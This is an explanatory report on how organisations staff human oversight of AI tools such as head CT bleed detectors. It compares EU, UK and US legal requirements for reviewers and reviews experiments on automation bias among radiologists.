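# Staffing human oversight of AI systems with people who understand both the system and the field it is used in

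## What a human reviewer of an AI system does and needs to know

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching an AI system in use and stepping in when its outputs, or the way people use them, could cause harm. Hospitals, benefits agencies and child protection services use AI systems to sort scans, score risks and draft records. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require competent people to oversee the systems they class as high-risk. The role is hard to fill because it requires knowledge of both the field, such as radiology or social work, and the particular AI system, and training in the field teaches a person little about the system.

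A hospital that buys software to detect bleeding inside the skull has to name somebody to oversee it. The software analyses head CT scans from the emergency department and flags those that appear to show a bleed, so that a radiologist reads them sooner. A missed bleed can delay surgery, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment. The hospital's radiologists may never have learned how the software reaches a result, and its IT staff can read the software's logs but cannot tell blood from a calcium deposit.

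In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) work through this case and conclude that oversight involves several people. They define human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that the organisation has assigned the work to someone and trained them for it, so a radiologist who happens to notice an incorrect flag does not count as oversight.

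| Role in the head CT example | What they watch | What they need to understand | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting radiologist | One patient's scan, with the tool's flag, highlighted regions and confidence score | Head CT interpretation; the tool's intended use and typical failures | Override the output, correct the report, call in other teams |
| Senior radiologists and clinical safety officers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly | Clinical risk, incident investigation, the system's behaviour over time | Restrict or suspend the tool, demand an update or retraining |
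| Compliance officers and regulators | Audit findings, adverse event reports, negligence claims | Regulation, auditing, safety evaluation | Order corrective action, restrict or withdraw approval |

The radiologist in this scheme is a case reviewer, who checks single outputs. The clinical safety officer is a system monitor, who looks across many cases for patterns such as drift, a change in accuracy over time as patients, scanners or practices change. The radiologist might override a false flag and correct the report. If similar overrides accumulate, the safety officer considers how many patients they could affect, and a governance committee can then limit the tool to certain patient groups. One person can hold several of these roles, and teams divide them in different ways. Some of the paper's authors created this example by filling in a template, so it is not evidence that hospitals organised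 this way catch more errors.

Not everyone would count the safety officer as an overseer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat monitoring a system's performance as an extra duty that an overseer may have, not as part of oversight itself. The wider definition is more useful for staffing, because some errors show up only in totals and someone has to check them. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes AI tools in radiology as commonly unmonitored once in use. One reason is that someone must go back to the patient's records, the radiology report or the images to learn whether a tool was right, and *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) calls the time and expertise this takes prohibitive. Radiologists also often resist when hospitals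 ask them to verify results as they work.

### Monitoring and intervention

Gaube and colleagues divide the reviewer's work into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds when the relevant cue is available, the person notices it, and the person interprets it correctly. Each step can fail separately. If a technical fault keeps a scan from reaching the AI server, and the software marks only suspected bleeds, the unprocessed scan can look the same as one in which the software found no bleed, so even a skilled radiologist has no cue to notice. On a busy night shift, the cue may be on the screen and the radiologist may miss it. The radiologist may also see a confidence score of 90% and take it for a 90% chance of bleeding, when this tool's scores overstate the probability.

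To intervene, a reviewer needs permission to act, the skill to do it and the willingness to accept the consequences. Reviewers who share the work must also coordinate. The action must be available in time, and its drawbacks must be tolerable. A radiologist can reject one of an AI tool's flags in seconds, but suspending the tool for the whole hospital requires someone with authority over its deployment, and the department must then manage its queue of scans without it.

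### System knowledge and domain knowledge

System knowledge is knowledge of one particular AI system. It answers questions such as these:

- What does a flag or a score mean, and how often is it right here?
- Which data did the provider use to train and test the system, and how far do those data resemble the local cases?
- Where does it fail?
- What changed in the last update, or in the scanners, forms and settings around it?

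Domain knowledge is knowledge of the field, and it answers different ones:

- Does this output fit this patient or this family?
- What else could explain the same picture?
- What does a mistake cost, both when the system raises a false alarm and when it misses something?

AI literacy, a general understanding of how AI systems work and fail, helps a person ask the questions in the first list but is not enough to answer them for a given product.

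Those answers vary a good deal, even between tools that do the same job. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested a bleed detector called RAPID ICH on 844 emergency scans at a Danish hospital. The tool found 55 of the 63 bleeds and raised 203 false alarms, so only 21% of its flags were right. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested an Aidoc product on 2,153 scans in Geneva, and 73% of its flags were right. A radiologist who moved from one hospital to the other would have to relearn how likely a flag is to be right.

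Part of the difference is arithmetic. The share of flags that are right depends on the tool's sensitivity (the share of real bleeds that it flags), its specificity (the share of clean scans that it leaves alone) and the prevalence of bleeding among the patients:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The Danish figures were 87.3% for sensitivity, 74% for specificity and 7.5% for the share of scans showing a bleed. Out of 1,000 such scans, the tool flags about 65 of the 75 with a bleed and about 240 of the 925 without one, so about 21% of its flags are right. Some earlier tests of RAPID ICH used sets of scans in which 52% showed a bleed. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 78% of the flags in such a set would be right. A reviewer who has read only the report of such a test could therefore expect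 the tool's flags to be right far more often than they are.

The version also matters. Antulov and colleagues tested version 1.0 on scans from 2021. In its filing with the US regulator, the provider reports a specificity of 94.3% for that version, well above what the Danish hospital found, and 100% for version 3.0. Both experience with the old version and the filing may be poor guides to how the new version performs. Some questions on the first list have no public answer because makers of commercial tools do not fully disclose their training data.

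### Errors that each kind of knowledge reveals

Recognising most false alarms on head CT takes domain knowledge. Of the 101 false alarms in Geneva, 35 came from thickening of the membranes around the brain, 16 from dense masses and 10 from calcium deposits. These are familiar to someone trained to read the images, but anyone else sees white patches that the software has coloured in. In social work, *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers, quotes a social worker whose transcription tool recorded suicidal thoughts that the client had never mentioned. The summary could have seemed fine to a stranger, but the social worker knew what the client had said.

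*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a London trial in which Google's breast screening AI ran at two screening services without affecting patients' care. After about two weeks, the AI was recommending further tests for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recommended them for 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked suspicious mammograms above normal ones as well as it had before. The problem was the cut-off score for calling a woman back, which the team had set on data from 2016 and was applying to women screened in 2023. A radiologist looking at one of these cases would have seen only a single over-cautious recommendation. Finding the cause required counts across thousands of cases and knowledge of where the cut-off came from. After the team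 raised the cut-off, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human readers' rates.

Reviewers can catch some errors only if they understand both the AI system and the field it is used in. Epic, a company that makes hospital record software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before patients received tests or treatment. HealthITAnalytics put its accuracy at about 53% on data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that the model's inputs partly reflect doctors' own suspicions. If so, doctors have often already worked out that a patient may have sepsis when the model warns them. An engineer can see which inputs the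 model uses but has no particular reason to distrust a test order that improves its predictions, while a doctor knows that colleagues order a blood culture because they already suspect an infection but may not know that such orders influence the score.

The common practice of choosing a reviewer for subject knowledge therefore does not always work. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, ask whether the reviewer should understand the business process or the AI tool and where it might fail, and whether that person needs authority to override it. They advise organisations to decide the aim of oversight first, and for accuracy they would pick someone who knows the subject matter. That works for calcium deposits, but in the sepsis and breast screening cases, where accuracy was also the concern, subject knowledge alone would not have found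 the cause. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) allows for both experts in the field and people trained to spot AI failures who have no expertise in the task.

### What hiring can supply

Knowledge is only part of what makes an overseer effective. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it.
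- **Self-control:** the person can decide on that action and carry it through, which a sleep-deprived or inattentive person may fail to do.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

According to the paper, the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation that withholds one of the three therefore has no good grounds for blaming the overseer. Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because they see it as something that helps a person meet the conditions. All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

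Hiring contributes most to epistemic access, but it can provide only part of it. A hospital can recruit a radiologist with years of head CT experience or an analyst who understands machine learning, but neither will already know how often the tool's flags are right among the hospital's own patients, because that knowledge comes from the provider's documents and from local data that somebody has to collect. Instruction may not provide this knowledge either. Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute describes an organisation that gives its new overseer two sheets of paper on bias and errors and considers the requirement met. Laux points out that the organisation would have to test the person afterwards to know whether the instructions worked.

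Careful recruitment also helps with self-control and intentions, since conscientious people are more likely to stay attentive and take the duty seriously. But the job can undo this. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reviewers get their causal power almost entirely from others. The provider builds the override function, and the deployer, the organisation using the system, grants the authority and time to use it.

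*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) on AI and simpler automated systems, describes two government programmes in which the organisation failed to support its reviewers. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to claim back supposed overpayments, staff could in theory stop a wrong debt notice. But management rewarded the volume of notices, and many employees passed them on without a proper check. Both are examples of nominal review, in which a reviewer is assigned but lacks the knowledge, time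 or authority to change the outcome. Better-qualified staff would have faced the same pressure from management.

Even a knowledgeable reviewer with real authority is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. The output replaces the person's own search for evidence. Sterz and colleagues note that this is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then reasonable to turn one's attention to other work. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness. People also make false overrides, rejecting outputs that were right, and are more likely to do so when most of a tool's flags are wrong. The Geneva study by Pedrini and colleagues suggests what automation bias could cause reviewers to miss. The software found only two of eight chronic subdural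 bleeds, older collections of blood that stand out less on CT. The radiology residents, who did not see the software's results, found all eight. The study was not designed to show how many they would have found if they had first seen that the software reported no bleed.

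## What laws require of the people assigned to oversight

The EU's AI Act requires the provider, which makes the AI system, to design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must choose competent people to do this and give them what they need. Both duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, public administration and medicine.

### The provider's duty and the deployer's duty

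Article 14, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint in full, covers the provider's side. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
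- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Most of this list concerns knowledge of the system and the power to act. It omits domain knowledge, which a radiologist needs to decide when to disregard a flagged bleed. The provider also only has to enable these things, so a clear manual, a well-designed screen and a working override button could be enough, even if the radiologist never opens the manual.

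The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page says that deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the necessary support. The article defines none of these four terms. It specifies no degree, licence, number of training hours or maximum caseload, and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. "Support" could include enough time for each case, but a deployer could also read it as access to a helpdesk.

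Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A case reviewer can rarely do this monitoring alone. In the London breast screening trial, only counts across thousands of cases showed that the AI was recommending further tests for too many women. A hospital in that position would need a system monitor as well as radiologists. The competence rule does not distinguish between the two roles.

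Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can match faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not specify what either person should know. Two reviewers who are good at comparing faces, but do not know which faces the system tends to confuse, could both approve the same wrong match. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats a double check as disproportionate.

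### Later dates and a weaker literacy duty

The high-risk duties are not yet binding. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed on 8 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. It did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26. The law was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

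The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Software that detects bleeding on head CT would normally belong here.

The rules will not apply to many systems right away. A system already on the market when they start is covered only if its design later changes significantly, and further copies of the same model share this exemption. Even so, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using a bleed detector that first went on sale before August 2028, and Article 26(2) would not require it to find a competent overseer unless the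 design changed significantly.

The provider's duty may also shrink for AI in products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, so that certain AI Act requirements can be limited. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital would still have to find competent people even if the law required less of the company that designed the tool.

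The amendment changed one duty that already applied, the AI literacy duty in Article 4. This duty binds providers and deployers of all AI systems, whether high-risk or not. They used to have to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms most. A hospital could probably satisfy the new Article 4 by offering a suitable course, even if some radiologists learned little from it. That would not satisfy Article 26(2), which requires the person assigned to oversight to have the necessary competence.

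Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that software takes alone and that seriously affect people. In August 2026, National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reported that a European regulator had fined an online platform for deactivating accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without any human assessment. The decision followed complaints from 171 people and was still open to appeal. The article advises businesses that a nominal review is unlikely to be enough, and that the reviewer needs sufficient information, authority and ability to depart from the recommendation. But the platform had no reviewer, so the case does not show how competent one would have to be.

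### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

In the UK, the quality of human review helps determine which rules apply to a decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The safeguards apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as the refusal of a benefit, and no human was meaningfully involved in making it. The person affected can then ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

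The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained what counts as meaningful in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
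- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The fourth point requires system knowledge more explicitly than anything in Article 26(2) of the AI Act. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *New ICO guidance on ADM*, reads the draft as putting more weight than before on the capacity of the person involved. The reviewer has to meet the criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks do not count, because they would leave some people without a review. Having helped to design the system does not count either. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the human took part.

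In the UK, an organisation that lacks such reviewers may still be able to use the system if it applies the safeguards. The AI Act will not offer that choice for high-risk systems. The UK organisation still needs somebody competent to handle requests for human intervention, although probably for far fewer cases. If the decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as health records, it also needs either the person's explicit consent or a recognised public interest together with a contract or legal authority. Public bodies often have further duties. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) points out that human review and transparency obligations can apply to their decisions even outside these rules.

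The ICO's work on recruitment shows how workload can undermine a review that looks adequate. Most of the employers it spoke to believed that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and made the selection. But the ICO found in *Meaningful human involvement* that employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. In one case study, the software rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button, so the same hiring round can include meaningful review for the successful candidates but not for the others.

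The manager in this example had training and authority but did not review the red candidates properly. The draft guidance nevertheless sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per decision. Its test is whether review took place, and the employer has to work out how many people that takes.

The ICO has since extended the same criteria to AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that in October the regulator told organisations to assess the whole chain of decisions, since human input at one point may not amount to meaningful review of the outcome. A reviewer who approves an agent's final recommendation to stop a benefit may therefore also need to know which records the agent searched and what it left out.

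The March guidance was probably still a draft in mid-November 2026, since the contents page of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The consultation had closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*, published in August, said the final version was expected that summer. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). A statutory code of practice will follow, but Mondaq does not expect it to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, so its wording on reviewers will matter more than the draft's.

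### Training and licences in the United States

US rules on reviewers apply to particular users of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must make sure that the operators of these systems have adequate training and assessment to interpret the output and manage its risks. They must also provide human oversight suited to the use. The memorandum goes further than Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act by explicitly mentioning assessment, but each agency decides what to assess and what counts as passing. The memorandum does not bind private hospitals or insurers.

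Several states require a licensed clinician to make certain health insurance decisions. Health insurers use software to help judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, and patients can go without treatment if the answer is no. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues in the request may make that determination. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. Arizona's HB 2175, effective July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review a claim or request individually before denying it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

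Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, applies a similar rule in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot is designed to run in six states from January 2026 to the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to help check requests for selected services, including skin substitutes and certain nerve stimulators. Software can help approve a request, but only an appropriately licensed clinician can decide that a service does not qualify for payment.

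Under all three rules, clinicians spend their time on refusals, where a mistake can deprive a patient of treatment. This reduces the number of scarce staff needed, but these reviewers will not see many of the cases the software wrongly approved. Someone else would have to find those by looking at the totals.

An inspector can verify a licence in minutes. A licence is evidence of domain knowledge, and California also requires that the knowledge fit the clinical question, so a dermatologist should not be deciding on spinal surgery. But a doctor can hold a licence without knowing what data the insurer's software used or for which patients it tends to be wrong. California partly addresses this by regulating the software, which must take account of the individual patient's clinical circumstances, may not rely only on data about groups, and must be open to inspection. These rules may reduce the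 number of bad recommendations, but they do not help the doctor recognise the ones that remain.

A licence also does not protect the reviewer from pressure. WISeR pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews prevent, adjusted for quality, so a fully qualified clinician may work for an employer that earns more from refusals. A licence alone therefore cannot ensure that the reviewer meets Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions. Arizona's law addresses this problem in principle by requiring independent judgment, but it sets no minimum time for a review, and some insurers' doctors have spent very little time on each claim.

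| Rule | Qualification | Authority | System knowledge | How anyone checks competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | "Necessary" competence and training | "Necessary" authority; able to override and stop | Capacities, limitations and meaning of outputs | No test set |
| UK draft guidance | Suitable training and qualifications | Can alter each decision before it applies | Logic, outputs, limitations and risks | No test set; organisations keep records of involvement |
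| M-25-21 | Adequate training | Oversight suited to the use | Enough to interpret outputs and manage risks | Assessment designed by each agency |
| California, Arizona and WISeR | Clinical licence | Takes the decision to refuse | No set level | Licensing, which covers medicine |

### Checklists and real tests

The rules that require system knowledge are therefore the ones that lack a ready way to check it. Langer and colleagues describe two approaches for auditors. The first is a checklist of whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, whether they have been trained on the system's limitations, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap and resembles existing audits, but a deployer can meet every requirement without anyone learning whether the overseer catches errors. A longer list does not solve the problem, because auditors could keep adding requirements about skills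 or shift lengths indefinitely.

The second approach is an experiment in which people oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override the system correctly. The same method can compare designs, such as two ways of explaining an output. It measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one setting may not carry over to another. The organisation might also have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

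In the Danish trial, the bleed detector missed 8 bleeds in 844 scans, or about one in every 105 scans. To see how a radiologist handled 30 such misses in ordinary work, an examiner would have to follow more than 3,000 scans. If the radiologist caught 24 of the 30, the 95% confidence interval around that 80% would run from roughly 63% to 90%, which would hardly distinguish an excellent reviewer from a mediocre one. An examiner could save time by planting known errors among the scans, but a radiologist who meets an error every few minutes is likely to be more alert than one on a normal night shift.

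Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment only when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but it would miss the worrying deployers, whose paperwork is complete but whose reviewers approve everything, because their checklist results would be clear. Testing some deployers chosen at random, or because their reviewers almost never override the system, would be more likely to find them.

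A third possibility is to let contracts do some of the work. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a regulator can see that a deployer assigned and trained someone, but can hardly see whether that person is able to override the system. In Bauer's model, a provider shows that its human backup is real by promising to pay the client if the work fails. The client can collect only if it can prove the failure. If it could do so half the time, the promise would have to be worth twice the loss to compensate it on average, and more generally:

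minimum promised payment = value at stake ÷ probability of proving the failure

Courts may refuse to enforce a payment well above the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as a reason to enforce one. The proposal is therefore theoretical, and its author runs a compliance firm. It would also do little for benefit claimants or patients, because they are not parties to the contract.

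### Who the overseer should be

In *"Human Oversight" in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act: What, When and by Whom?* (2023), the legal scholar Lena Enqvist analysed the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and asked who should carry out the oversight. The final Act leaves much of that question open. It describes the overseer by qualities such as competence and authority, but does not name a profession or a position in the organisation. For the bleed detector, the overseer could be the reporting radiologist, a clinical safety officer or both.

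The choice is harder because the provider and the deployer have separate duties. Under Article 14, the provider must identify the oversight measures before it sells the system, when it cannot know who will be working at a particular hospital. The deployer then has to find people who can carry them out. If the provider designed its screen for an experienced neuroradiologist and the hospital has a junior doctor on duty at night, both organisations may have met their legal duties, at least on paper, and the scan may still not get a competent review.

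There is nevertheless a reasonable case for leaving competence undefined. The necessary skills vary widely between settings. Langer and colleagues contrast an overseer of autonomous vehicles, who may have to stay vigilant for long periods, with one in hiring or credit scoring, who may need training in ethical reasoning. A standard that suited both would have to be very general. A detailed standard would also go out of date quickly, since an update can change how often a tool's flags are right. And a compulsory certificate would reduce the number of people allowed to do the work, which would hurt small clinics and councils most. EU legislators relied on a similar concern about small organisations when they relaxed Article 4.

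But vague rules also burden small organisations. Langer and colleagues argue that without testable standards, a small firm cannot be sure it complies and may put off using AI, while almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. A deployer whose reviewers missed an error could always argue afterwards that its approach had been the best possible. European and international standards bodies are working on more concrete criteria, and the postponement gives them time to finish.

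The case for flexibility is strongest on what counts as competence, because a hospital and a benefits agency need different people. It is a much weaker reason to let deployers skip testing. A law could let each deployer decide what its reviewers must know about the system, but still require it to write that down before deployment, test the reviewers on real errors from its own cases and show the results to an inspector. None of the rules compared here requires all of this.

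## When medical expertise and AI training help a reviewer catch errors

A deployer that tests its reviewers on real cases has to count both how many of the system's errors they correct and how many of its correct outputs they wrongly overrule, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless.

### How much a review adds

Suppose an AI system is wrong with probability p. The reviewer turns a wrong output into a right one with probability h, and a right output into a wrong one with probability f. Compared with accepting every output unread, review changes accuracy by:

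change in accuracy = p × h − (1 − p) × f

A reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 2% of right ones can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the system is wrong. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 30 of them and wrongly changes 19 of the 950 right outputs, so accuracy rises by 1.1 percentage points. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 6 errors and wrongly changes about 20 right outputs, so accuracy falls by 1.4 points. The two effects cancel out when the system's error rate equals f ÷ (h + f), where h is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects and f is the share of right outputs the reviewer wrongly changes. For this reviewer, that rate is 3.2%.

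The calculation assumes only two possible answers, such as bleed or no bleed, so rejecting the wrong one always gives the right one. With more possible diagnoses, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, so h should include only the changes that result in the right answer.

It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are in medicine. If a correction prevents harm B and a false override causes harm C, the net benefit per output is:

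p × h × B − (1 − p) × f × C

At the 1% error rate, review is worthwhile if B is more than 3.3 times C. A reviewer who mostly catches missed bleeds, and whose false overrides mostly send healthy patients for a second look, would probably exceed that ratio easily. At the 5% error rate, review can stop being worthwhile once the severity of each mistake is considered. For example, a reviewer who mostly clears false alarms but occasionally dismisses a real bleed does more harm than good if a dismissed bleed is more than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm left in place.

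In practice, h and f probably change with p too, because people who rarely see errors stop looking for them. Some tools also have error rates far above 1%. The bleed detector in the Danish trial was wrong on 211 of 844 scans (25%), and a reviewer with the same h and f would add 13.5 points there.

### Experience in the field

Experience in the field usually raises h, but by very different amounts in different experiments. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising what a breast image shows. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

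When the AI's suggestion was right, all three experience groups chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were correct in 19.8% of cases, moderately experienced readers in 24.8% and very experienced readers in 45.5%. The very experienced readers therefore resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still erred in more than half of these cases. There were only five very experienced readers, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for anyone. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions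 can mislead radiologists, but it gives little indication of how much accuracy a real screening service would lose.

An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases, two of them with wrong advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Of the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both wrong-advice cases, compared with 42% of the other physicians. The full breakdown implies that radiologists correctly diagnosed about 50% of wrong-advice cases and the other physicians about 38%.

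The radiologists rated advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnoses. A reviewer who says in an interview that they are sceptical of AI may therefore be no harder to mislead than other reviewers. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, predicted which doctors would be swayed by wrong advice.

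Part of the reason may be that two cases per doctor is a very short test. If every radiologist had an even chance of catching the error in each case, 25% would miss both errors and 25% would catch both. The actual figures were both 28%, so luck could account for most of the apparent difference between reliable and unreliable radiologists, and a hospital could not use a test like this to choose its reviewers.

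The cases differed more clearly. Wrong advice was especially damaging when the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers are known to miss things. To help there, a reviewer has to know where people in the field tend to go wrong and check those places regardless of the advice.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without a commercial product that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). The two readings were at least four weeks apart, and the software raised a false alarm on ten of the scans. Without the software, the three inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in 7 of 30, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these spots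 instead of 9. The three most experienced readers, all certified neuroradiologists, rated the spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

The inexperienced readers also gained the most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% because the software marked real aneurysms they had missed on their own. A hospital that kept junior readers away from the tool to protect them from false alarms would lose that benefit. Legal concerns, as well as knowledge, influenced whether readers rejected a mark. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

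*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which medical experience gave much stronger protection against AI errors. Twenty radiology residents received written descriptions of breast images together with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

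The difference in tasks probably explains most of why residents with one rotation appeared to resist wrong advice better than radiologists with 15 years' experience. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to find the evidence before judging the advice. The residents' written cases already described the findings, and the wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones, so a resident who knew the rules could see that the estimate contradicted the findings.

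The two breast imaging experiments report accuracy under both right and wrong advice, so h and f follow directly, and with them the error rate above which review would improve on the AI's own output:

| Reviewers | Right when the AI was wrong (h) | Wrong when the AI was right (f) | Review helps if the AI's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
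| Same study, moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Same study, very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early-stage residents | 45.3% | 22.7% | 33% |
| Same study, advanced residents | 89.3% | 9.3% | 9% |

These thresholds are too high to apply in a working hospital. For instance, radiologists often disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories, and every such disagreement with a correct suggestion counts towards f. The comparison between groups is still informative. In the mammogram experiment, the benefit of experience came almost entirely from a better h, while the advanced residents did better on both h and f.

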